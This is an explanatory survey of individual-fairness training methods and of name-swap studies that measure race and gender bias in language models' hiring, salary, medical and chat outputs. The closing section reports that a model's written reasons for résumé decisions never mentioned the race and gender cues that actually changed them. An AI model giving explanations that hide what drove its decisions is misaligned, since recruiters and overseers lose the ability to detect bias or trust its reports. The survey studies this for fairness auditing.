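The second task was to predict from census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The researchers used three sensitive directions: the gender column, the race column, and the weights of a simple model that predicts gender from all the other features. They then ran two tests using copies of each person's record. In one, two copies differed only in whether the person was a husband or a wife. In the other, four copies covered the combinations of two genders and two racial categories.

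The table gives the share of people whose copies all got the same prediction. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. It is a better measure here than overall accuracy because only a quarter of the people were high earners. The last column gives the typical gap, in percentage points, between how often the model correctly classified men and women in the same income class.

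| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same for husband and wife | Same for gender and race | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 |

SenSR reduced the flip rate for husbands and wives from 15.2% to 6.6% but lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Yurochkin and colleagues present this as generalization, because none of the three directions was simply "husband" or "wife". But the simple model was trained to predict gender, and being recorded as a husband or wife nearly determines gender. The model's weights must have pointed partly in that direction, so the test was closer to the training than it sounds.

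Projection deletes the sensitive directions from the data before training. The model then cannot use the gender or race column, which explains its perfect score in the third column of the table. In the two-feature example, projection would reach the same result as SenSR with much less work. Here it did far less than SenSR for husbands and wives, even though both used the same three directions. This is presumably because SenSR's budget also allows small moves in other directions, where proxies for gender remain, so training makes the model less sensitive to those moves too.

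Adversarial debiasing had the opposite pattern, with a much smaller gap between men and women but lower consistency than ordinary training. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) developed the method to achieve group fairness. A second network, the adversary, predicts each person's group from the main model's prediction. The main model is trained to predict accurately while making the adversary less accurate, and the algorithm removes any part of an update that would help the adversary. If the adversary receives only the main model's prediction, this pushes the model toward demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, the aim is equalized odds, which Zhang and colleagues achieved to within 1% on the same census data.

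Their own small example suggests why consistency can fall. A model takes two inputs: a person's group $r$, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement $u$ that averages one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives log-odds of about $0.7u + 0.7r$. Adversarial training for demographic parity gives $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. The negative weight on $r$ cancels the average difference in $u$, so the two groups get the same distribution of predictions. But changing $r$ from 0 to 1 with $u$ fixed lowers the debiased model's log-odds by 0.6, almost as large a change as the 0.7 increase in the ordinary model.

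### What the fairness certificate guarantees

After training, a developer can measure how much the worst permitted movement raises the average loss:

$$\max_{Q:\, W(Q, P_n) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell]$$

Yurochkin and colleagues call this number a certificate of individual fairness. They prove that, with high probability, it is close to the value for the whole population the training examples came from. If it is small, moving people to comparable positions within the budget cannot make the model perform much worse on average.

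This certificate is weaker than the condition of Dwork and colleagues, which covers every pair of people. A small average can hide a few people for whom the change matters a lot. The certificate also concerns errors, so it doesn't count a change that moves a prediction closer to the label. To compute it, the developer has to find the worst movement, but for a neural network a step-by-step search can miss the worst input, which makes the computed number too low. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead builds a guarantee of individual fairness into the training of a neural network, and takes about a quarter as long as an earlier method with such a guarantee.

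The larger limitation is the distance. Most of the possible error in the certificate shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but one part of the bound does not:

$$\frac{L\, \delta_c\, D^2}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

Here $\delta_c$ measures how far the chosen squared distance can be from the correct one, $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with distance. More data helps only if it also brings the chosen distance closer to the correct one. A hiring model that gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges can have an excellent certificate if the distance ignores gender but gives full weight to the choice of college.

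### Penalizing the largest change

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, changed what the search looks for. Their method, Sensitive Set Invariance or SenSeI, finds the comparable input whose output differs most from the original output, whether or not the new output is less accurate. It then adds a penalty for that difference to the ordinary loss. If $h(x)$ is the model's output and $D$ is now the mean squared difference between two sets of logits, the objective is

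$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(x), y)\right] + \rho\, R(h)$$

$$R(h) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda\epsilon + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'}\left(D(h(x), h(x')) - \lambda\, d(x, x')\right)\right]\right\}$$

In the hiring model with $w_q = 1$ and $w_a = 0.5$, a suitable candidate with $q = 2$ and $a = -1$ scores 1.5. SenSR moves $a$ to −3, because the resulting score of 0.5 gives the larger loss. SenSeI moves $a$ to 3, because the resulting score of 3.5 is further from the original. SenSR would never train on the change to 3, although it shows just as clearly that gender cues affect the score.

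The penalty does not use the label, so accuracy and fairness are separate terms, and the developer can adjust the balance between them through $\rho$. If the penalty $R(h)$ is at most $\delta$, then at most a share $\delta/\tau$ of people could have their output change by $\tau$ or more under a move of at most $\epsilon$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, that is at most one person in ten. But as with the condition of Dwork and colleagues, a model can meet this one trivially by giving everyone the same output.

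Yurochkin and Sun compared SenSeI with ordinary training, SenSR and logit pairing on toxic comment detection. They represented each comment with the language model BERT and used 25 of 50 identity terms in training, chosen at random for each of ten runs. For each test comment that contained one of the 50 terms, they made 50 versions, one with each term. The third column below gives the share of these comments for which the decision was the same in all 50 versions, and the fourth gives the average standard deviation of the toxicity score across the versions.

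| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same decision for all 50 terms | Spread of scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 0.072 |
| Logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 0.032 |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 0.043 |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 0.029 |

All three methods helped, but the decision still changed for more than a fifth of the comments. SenSeI beat logit pairing by one percentage point, but the reported uncertainty on each figure is four to five points. The researchers suggest that SenSeI can generalize to unseen terms because it searches for a harmful change to every comment, including comments without a listed term. Their scores combine trained and unseen terms, so they do not show whether SenSeI generalized.

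The researchers also set the budget to zero for this task, so SenSR and SenSeI searched only along the 25 sensitive directions. Projecting out those directions would have made the classifier completely insensitive to them and might have done as well here, but the comparison did not include projection.

The three methods performed almost equally well on a second task, predicting which of 28 occupations a short online biography describes. Swapping the person's gender left the prediction unchanged for 94.2% of biographies after ordinary training and for 97.4% to 97.7% after training with the three methods. The typical difference between men and women in how often the model correctly identified their occupation fell from 12.0 points to about 8.7. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 84%. The model lost almost no accuracy by ignoring pronouns because they add little information about a person's job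 to the rest of the biography.

Improving fairness reduced accuracy more on the census data. With a strong penalty, SenSeI's balanced accuracy was 76.8%, about six points below ordinary training. Its predictions stayed the same for 94.5% of people when "husband" and "wife" were swapped, slightly more than with SenSR, and its gender gap was 4.3 points, compared with SenSR's 6.8. Its consistency across gender and race was 96.3%, a little lower than SenSR's. The comparison left out logit pairing because that method needs words to swap.

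### Learning the distance from judgments

Both methods assume that someone has already decided which differences matter. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) offer two ways to estimate a distance. FACE takes groups of inputs that should be treated alike and removes the main directions in which the members of each group differ, as SenSR did with baby names. EXPLORE takes pairs of inputs that people have judged comparable or not comparable, and fits a distance for which

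$$P(\text{judged comparable}) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,d(x, x')^2}}$$

The probability is 1 at distance zero and about 54% at distance one. FACE makes better use of the data if the groups are uniform, while EXPLORE handles inconsistent judgments better.

The researchers tested both methods on word embeddings. FACE learned its distance from baby names alone. EXPLORE also used pairs of names as comparable examples, but added positive and negative words as examples of pairs that are not comparable. The tests covered seven unfair associations, such as male names with careers and female names with family. Each method made five of them statistically insignificant, including one between science and male words that did not involve names. Neither method removed the association between mathematics and male words, possibly because the comparable examples were all names, which do not capture everything that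 marks a word as male.

SenSR did better on the census data with a distance from EXPLORE. Predictions for husbands and wives agreed for 96.6% of people, up from 93.4%, and balanced accuracy rose from 78.9% to 79.4%. Mukherjee and colleagues labeled pairs by income class rather than by human judgment, counting a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same class and any two people as not comparable if their classes differed. This makes recorded income the standard for who deserves equal treatment, so if women in the data were underpaid for the same work, the distance reflects that underpayment.

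Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use an easier question, whether person A is more similar to B or to C. Their method tolerates some wrong answers. They trained networks with SenSeI on a distance estimated from such answers, then measured how much a search for comparable inputs could raise the loss. On two artificial data sets and three real ones, the result differed by less than 1% between searches using the estimated distance and searches using the true one. But the researchers had generated the true distance at random and simulated the answers from it, and real experts may not answer as if they had any single distance in mind.

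### Tests on realistic people

The census tests above changed a column or two in a person's record, and a model can pass them by ignoring those columns. Li, Xia and Liu (2022), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, therefore compared the model's scores for pairs of real people who had the same label and nearly the same other features.

They also object to the inputs that SenSR and SenSeI train on. If age is the sensitive attribute, the search may produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate, or a person with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. A classifier they trained only on altered records generated by SenSeI was 54% accurate on real census data, compared with 85% for one trained on the original records.

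Their alternative is a generative model that produces realistic records of comparable people with other sensitive attributes. In one version, training uses whichever of these records has the highest loss, which is much like SenSR except that the choice is limited to the generated records. The table shows the average difference in score between comparable people, on a scale of 0 to 100, for neural networks trained on the census data. The last column gives the AUC, in percent, for ranking high earners above other people.

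| Training | Difference, high earners | Difference, others | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 13.0 | 88.2 |
| Projection | 32.4 | 13.6 | 87.4 |
| SenSR | 28.7 | 14.9 | 86.0 |
| SenSeI | 27.9 | 13.2 | 86.4 |
| Worst realistic record | 17.5 | 5.5 | 87.9 |

SenSR and SenSeI reduced the difference between comparable high earners by only about 14% and 16%, and did not reduce it at all for other people, which is much worse than the husband-and-wife test suggested. The comparison favors the new method, because Li and colleagues trained their generator on the same definition of "comparable" that they used in the test, while SenSR and SenSeI used a different distance. But a developer whose distance doesn't quite match the one that matters in use faces the same problem, and the older methods did little in that situation.

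Other researchers still compare similar people but don't search for the worst case. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) leaves the trained model unchanged and smooths its outputs across a network of similar people in a single calculation. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, argue that requiring every close pair to agree can be too strict, since a few difficult pairs may force large changes in the model. They penalize the difference between a person's prediction and the weighted average for similar people, which also shows which individuals the model treats unusually. However, differences in opposite directions can cancel, so a person's prediction can match the average of their neighbors' predictions while being very different from each of them.

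## What attribute swaps reveal in language models, 2024 to 2026

A large language model can screen résumés, estimate salaries and write stories without separate training for each task, and a bias in one task may not appear in another. Researchers have therefore tested each task separately by changing names, pronouns and other signs of a sensitive attribute. Most of the gaps they found in hiring are a few percentage points or less, but results differ on which groups the models favor. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favored women in one of three experiments and men in the other two.

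### Scores for 361,000 résumés

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's education, work history and skills at random from real data, then added a name typical of Black or white men or women. Because the résumés are not matched pairs, the groups are comparable only on average, as in the experiments on human employers.

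The table compares each group with white men. The last column gives the difference in the chance of scoring at least 80, which about 35% of all applicants did.

| Applicants | Average score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

The gender gap was three times as large among Black applicants (0.68 points) as among white ones (0.22). A comparison by race alone would have hidden most of the penalty for Black men. Black women scored higher than white women, so Black applicants averaged only 0.07 points lower than white ones.

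GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points on the 100-point scale is equivalent to about six in every hundred Black men losing five points, for example scoring 75 instead of 80.

The results held when An and colleagues added a real job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Among applicants from California and New York, women's advantage was larger and the penalty for Black men was smaller than among applicants from Florida, Georgia and Texas. The model may be responding to each state's politics, but five states are too few to establish that.

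*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, summarizes a later version of the study that added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men with the same qualifications.

### Yes-or-no decisions by fourteen models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to invite applicants to a phone screening, using matched pairs that differed only in the applicant's name. The study included 24,024 pairs with one Black and one white name, across about 6,000 real job advertisements.

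Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues had found among large American employers. It also accepted men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these gaps could be due to chance given the number of models tested. Of the 12 newer models with gender results, ten favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two had no clear gap.

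The table gives the signed counterfactual gap, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The flip rates were higher than these gaps. Changing the name changed GPT-3.5's decision in 5.8% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B's in 15.2%. Llama had the largest racial gap (3.01 points in favor of Black names), with about 2,180 flips favoring the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Gao and colleagues did not report how often decisions flip between two names of the same race, so most of those flips may be a reaction to any change of name.

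They suspect that post-training explains the reversal between GPT-3.5 and the newer models. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from general text and train it to answer the way they want. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates, and suggested the same cause, but neither study tested it.

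### Separating names from descriptions in salary estimates

Keita and colleagues found the opposite gender gap in salaries. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, none of them among the strongest models of 2026. They had each model estimate salaries as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version of a résumé, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

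The two versions also had different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for the man and "people manager" for the woman. Keita and colleagues built mixed versions of 300 of the résumés to separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the names and pronouns. Some had a man's name and pronouns with the female-coded description, and others had the reverse.

Let $S_{nd}$ be the average salary estimate when the name and pronouns are $n$ and the description is $d$, each either male ($M$) or female ($F$). The effect of the name and pronouns is

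$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{MM} - S_{FM}) + (S_{MF} - S_{FF})\right]$$

and the effect of the description is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{MM} - S_{MF}) + (S_{FM} - S_{FF})\right]$$

Each formula gives the effect of changing one cue while holding the other fixed, averaged over the other cue's two values. The two effects add up to $S_{MM} - S_{FF}$, the difference between the original versions.

The table gives these effects as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions. Parentheses mark effects that were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it by then.

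| Model and role | Name and pronouns | Description | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | (−0.41) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | (−0.19) | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | (+0.45) | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
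| Mistral, senior expert | (+0.47) | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The male-coded description raised the estimate in all eight cases, but a man's name and pronouns clearly did so in only four. For GPT-4o-mini, the whole gap may come from the description. The main study's unanimous result is therefore weaker evidence of a response to gender itself than it appears.

The description could still harm women. If recruiters and referees more often call women "empathetic" and men "decisive", a model that assigns higher salaries to people described as "decisive" will assign lower salaries to women on average, even if names don't affect its output. The description then acts as a proxy for gender, and training on name swaps alone would not remove its effect.

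### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments on GPT-3.5 differ in almost everything except the model.

| Study | What GPT-3.5 produced | Cues to identity | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Name | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screening | Name | Men 1.92 percentage points higher |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Name, pronouns, memberships, description | Men 1.0% to 1.4% higher |

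Part of the disagreement comes from what the models are asked to produce. A salary estimate partly predicts what employers pay, and men earn more on average, so a model could expect a man to earn more and still prefer to interview a woman. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but other studies also find that the type of output matters. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o gave Asian applicants' résumés significantly higher scores, but when it ranked résumés against one another, Black applicants did well, with an average rank of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for Native American applicants (lower is better).

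Keita and colleagues also had their models recommend jobs and write a short rationale for each applicant. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men. The rationales used warmer adjectives for women, though mostly because they repeated words from the descriptions. The job lists for men and women shared few titles, but this may not indicate bias, because in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to an identical prompt overlapped no more than the answers for a man and a woman did.

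The difference between a score and an invitation can't fully explain the conflict between An and Gao, since both outputs express how good an applicant seems. The two studies may have used different releases of GPT-3.5. Their prompts also differed. An and colleagues usually gave only a job title, while Gao and colleagues included the employer, the location and a structured profile. Even the same release can produce conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same dated version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

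Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. When Keita and colleagues instructed the models to base the salary only on the name, but still showed them the whole résumé, the gender gap grew in eight of ten cases. For Mistral in the role of an ordinary recruiter, it rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. They also cite an experiment by Haozhe An and others in which acceptance rates varied across 820 prompt templates. In another experiment they cite, by Karvonen and Marks, realistic context led to gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates.

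Studies also differ in how they signal identity and what they use as a comparison. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each application. The models recognized the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognized the white versions only 8% of the time and usually answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and white applicants in this study is therefore closer to comparing applicants who have a clear racial identity with applicants who have none.

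*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with copies that have no name. One Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, and one Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with any of the three. The comparison group matters because a tester who compared only Black names with no name would have reported a racial bias, although white names moved the rating in the same direction.

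Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, measured how close a model's numerical representation of a résumé was to that of a job description, in more than three million comparisons. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. Female names had the advantage in 11.1%. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, had ten models judge résumés and found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry.

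The model's generation probably matters too. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that newer models show less gender and racial bias, though bias related to educational background remains. But the reversal that Gao and colleagues describe depends on a single model from 2023. It also conflicts with An and colleagues' study of five models, most of which, including some from 2024, scored Black men lower than white men. The two studies tested different 2024 models, so the conflict may come from the models, the prompts or both.

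A developer therefore can't take the direction of a bias from the literature, and has to measure the baseline on the model, prompt and output that the developer will use. Pushing a hiring model toward women because GPT-3.5 favored men would worsen the bias in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested.

### Qualifications and proxies

Most of these experiments keep the applicant's qualifications the same, so they miss gaps that arise because groups differ in education and experience. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) try to separate the effects of qualifications from those of proxies.

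They built 60,884 résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so that age, gender, race, education, experience, state and name correlate roughly as they do among real workers. They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. This division follows American employment law, under which an employer may be able to justify a disparity that comes from job-related requirements. Seven models scored each applicant from 0 to 100. Three read only text, three read only images of the résumés, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read both.

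The calculation is similar to the one for names and descriptions. Let $Y(q, p)$ be the average score men would get if their qualifications were typical of group $q$ and their names and states typical of group $p$, where each group is men ($m$) or women ($f$). The effect through qualifications is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y(m,m) - Y(f,m)) + (Y(m,f) - Y(f,f))\right]$$

and the effect through proxies is

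$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y(m,m) - Y(m,f)) + (Y(f,m) - Y(f,f))\right]$$

Whatever difference remains between $Y(f,f)$ and the actual average for women is the direct effect of gender.

Suppose men average 72 and women 69. The men would average 70 with women's qualifications, 71 with women's names and states, and 68 with both.

1. The effect through qualifications is half of $(72 - 70) + (71 - 68)$, or 2.5 points.
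2. The effect through proxies is half of $(72 - 71) + (70 - 68)$, or 1.5 points.
3. The direct effect is $68 - 69 = -1$ point, slightly in favor of women.
4. The three effects add up to the total gap of 3 points.

A name swap in this example would reveal some of the effect through proxies and none of the effect through qualifications.

Yu and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering each combination of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute (gender or race). Qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect in 53 tests, only qualifications did in 6, and only proxies did in another 6. In 6 tests, the direct and indirect effects were significant but canceled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no effect.

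The direct effects are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests where the résumé had no photo and stated neither gender nor race. They conclude that the models infer the attribute from details such as names, but the calculation is supposed to count any effect that comes through the name as a proxy effect. If the name, state, age and qualifications stay fixed, nothing in the text can systematically reveal the applicant's gender. More likely, some of the effect of individual names was counted as direct because the researchers merged rare categories into broader ones to make the estimates more stable.

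They have not yet tested the method on a model with a known, deliberately added bias, which would show whether it assigns effects to the right path. They acknowledge that the split between qualifications and proxies depends on a judgment about what is relevant to the job.

Adding a computer-generated portrait noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The portraits may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, so changing the portrait is a less precise test than changing the name.

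### Medical tasks

Results in medicine also vary by task. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies published between 2021 and 2024 that were too different to pool into one estimate. One study found no discernible gender bias when GPT-4 and Google's Bard identified emotions. Another found significant gender bias in recommendation letters written by GPT-3.5.

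A model can write about patients in biased ways without biasing decisions about their care. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which GPT-4 invented patient cases that followed demographic stereotypes, and another in which using ChatGPT did not make doctors' decisions more biased by race or gender. Doctors still made the decisions in the second study. When Young and Matthews had a model assign urgency levels itself, gender swaps changed its decisions, more often to women's disadvantage.

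### Swapping the user's name in a chat

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* mainly examines how a chatbot treats its own users. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations or read it in a profile the user has written. In 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI took the opening messages of real chats and had the chatbot answer each one again under different user names. They tested six models on about 1.1 million messages, using names typical of men and women and of four racial or ethnic groups.

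In one message from a public data set, a user asked for "5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time for a user named Ashley, but only about 5% of the time for one named Anthony. With "some" in place of "5", ChatGPT gave both users the same mix of answers.

Because the answers vary from one run to the next, a single pair proves little. Even without any bias, Ashley will sometimes get education projects while Anthony gets engineering ones. The researchers therefore compared the share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype, $H_F$, with the share that would fit it if the two users traded answers, $H_R$:

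$$H = H_F - H_R$$

In the example, Ashley gets education projects and Anthony gets engineering projects in about $0.5 \times 0.95 = 47.5\%$ of pairs, and the reverse happens in $0.5 \times 0.05 = 2.5\%$. If every such pair counts as a harmful stereotype, $H$ is $47.5\% - 2.5\% = 45\%$. If both names had the same chance of getting each type of project, the two shares would be equal and $H$ would be zero.

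GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers. When the researchers told it which group received each answer, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they switched the groups. They then hid the groups and had GPT-4o decide which answer would stereotypically go to a woman and which to a man. On 50 pairs from public chats, its ratings for gender had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. For race, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian, 0.67 for Black and 0.34 for Hispanic users, each compared with white users.

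Across a random sample of English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models stayed below 1% in every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer. Answer quality did not differ significantly between men and women or between racial groups.

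GPT-4o-mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from the chatbot's memory as when it came from the user's profile.

Eloundou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for differences that need not be harmful. Comparing stories by GPT-4o-mini, it picked the version for a user with a female name as the one with more female pronouns for the main character 52.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Whether such answers should be identical is less clear than in hiring, since some users may enjoy a main character who resembles them. The same question arises when the chatbot recommends Asian restaurants to someone with an Asian name. Eloundou and colleagues recognize a case for personalization, but point out that a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is.

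Swapping names can't reveal every bias against users, because it keeps the message the same. People from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered less accurately for users with lower English proficiency. Swapping names would not detect that difference in accuracy.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's researchers also compared four models with earlier versions of the same models, which had learned to follow instructions but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for answers that score well. They chose 19 tasks that had shown bias and fitted a line to the gender stereotype rates before and after reinforcement learning. The slope is roughly the share of the earlier bias that remained.

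| Model | Share of bias remaining |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% |

Stereotype rates fell in every task. Other late changes to the models may have contributed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Part of the improvement may come from better answers. For the question "What is 44:4", the earlier GPT-4o-mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and gave a user named Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The final version divided 44 by 4 and gave both users the answer 11. Stories leave room for stereotypes, unlike correct answers to such questions, which may be why stories had the highest remaining rates.

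These results support the claim that post-training can greatly reduce stereotypes, but not that it makes models favor women and Black applicants. If post-training had overcorrected the chatbots, the net rate would often have been negative, and Eloundou and colleagues rarely found negative rates. Post-training could still affect hiring decisions differently. Testing this would require giving the same résumés to one model before and after post-training.

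## Instructions and internal edits that hide the attribute, 2023 to 2026

A company that screens résumés with a language model usually did not train the model and may be unable to retrain it. It can still delete names from the résumés or tell the model to ignore race and gender. If it has a copy of the model, it can also change the model's internal calculations so that race and gender have less influence on the answer.

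### Instructions in 70 kinds of decision

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested such instructions on Claude 2, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had a language model write 96 short descriptions of people awaiting a yes-or-no decision, with blanks for age, race and gender, and kept 70. These covered decisions such as job offers, mortgages, parole and organ transplants, and a yes was always the better outcome for the person. Filling the blanks with nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts, a data set known as DiscrimEval. A second version used names and pronouns in place of stated race and gender.

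They measured the signed counterfactual gap in the log-odds of a yes, relative to a 60-year-old white man, and called it the discrimination score. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

Without special instructions, Claude 2 favored women over men, non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It disfavored people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when names were the only cue, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. The choice of names may partly explain this, since human raters matched only 58% of the Black names to the intended race, compared with all of the white and Asian names.

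Two instructions worked especially well. One warned that discrimination for or against any group would have legal consequences. The other said that the description included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if the description had omitted them. With either instruction, the average score across seven groups was about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The model's answers still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so it had not simply given everyone the same answer.

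Writing the description in emotional language increased the bias, and writing it as a formal bulleted list reduced it. The scores varied about as much between writing styles as between instructions. Tamkin and colleagues warned that the results might differ for longer documents, such as résumés.

### The bias returns in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this with real résumés from information technology workers. They wrote four anti-bias instructions, one almost identical to the legal warning in the earlier study. The instructions worked again in simple prompts, leaving gaps close to zero.

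They then kept the instructions and made the prompts more realistic. Some prompts named the employer and included text about its culture from its careers page. Others added a rule that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in the study, averaged across the four instructions, was 12 points, and gaps under single instructions reached 15. The models also favored women over men, though usually by less.

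Small changes to the prompts had unpredictable effects. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the Meta prompts, but adding a strict selection rule brought it back.

Part of the explanation may be that the simple prompts were too easy. Four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants with these prompts, so few decisions were close enough to the threshold for a name to change them. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompts but only 40% with the realistic ones. The instructions may therefore have left a preference that appeared only when the model had to be selective. Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds partly to avoid this problem.

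All the gaps that appeared with realistic context favored Black and female applicants, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most newer models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted the statements. Post-training may explain the gaps. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that post-training shifts a model's internal representations of gender and race toward higher hiring odds, and its representation of disability toward lower ones.

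### Reasons that leave out race and gender

A recruiter may not be able to detect such bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks studied Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. They examined the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's identity. Race and gender never appeared as factors in its written reasoning.

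One of these résumés described an IT specialist with a military background. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview, and its stated reason was that the applicant's skills would transfer to a private company. When the name was Todd Baker, the model recommended against an interview, citing the applicant's lack of experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

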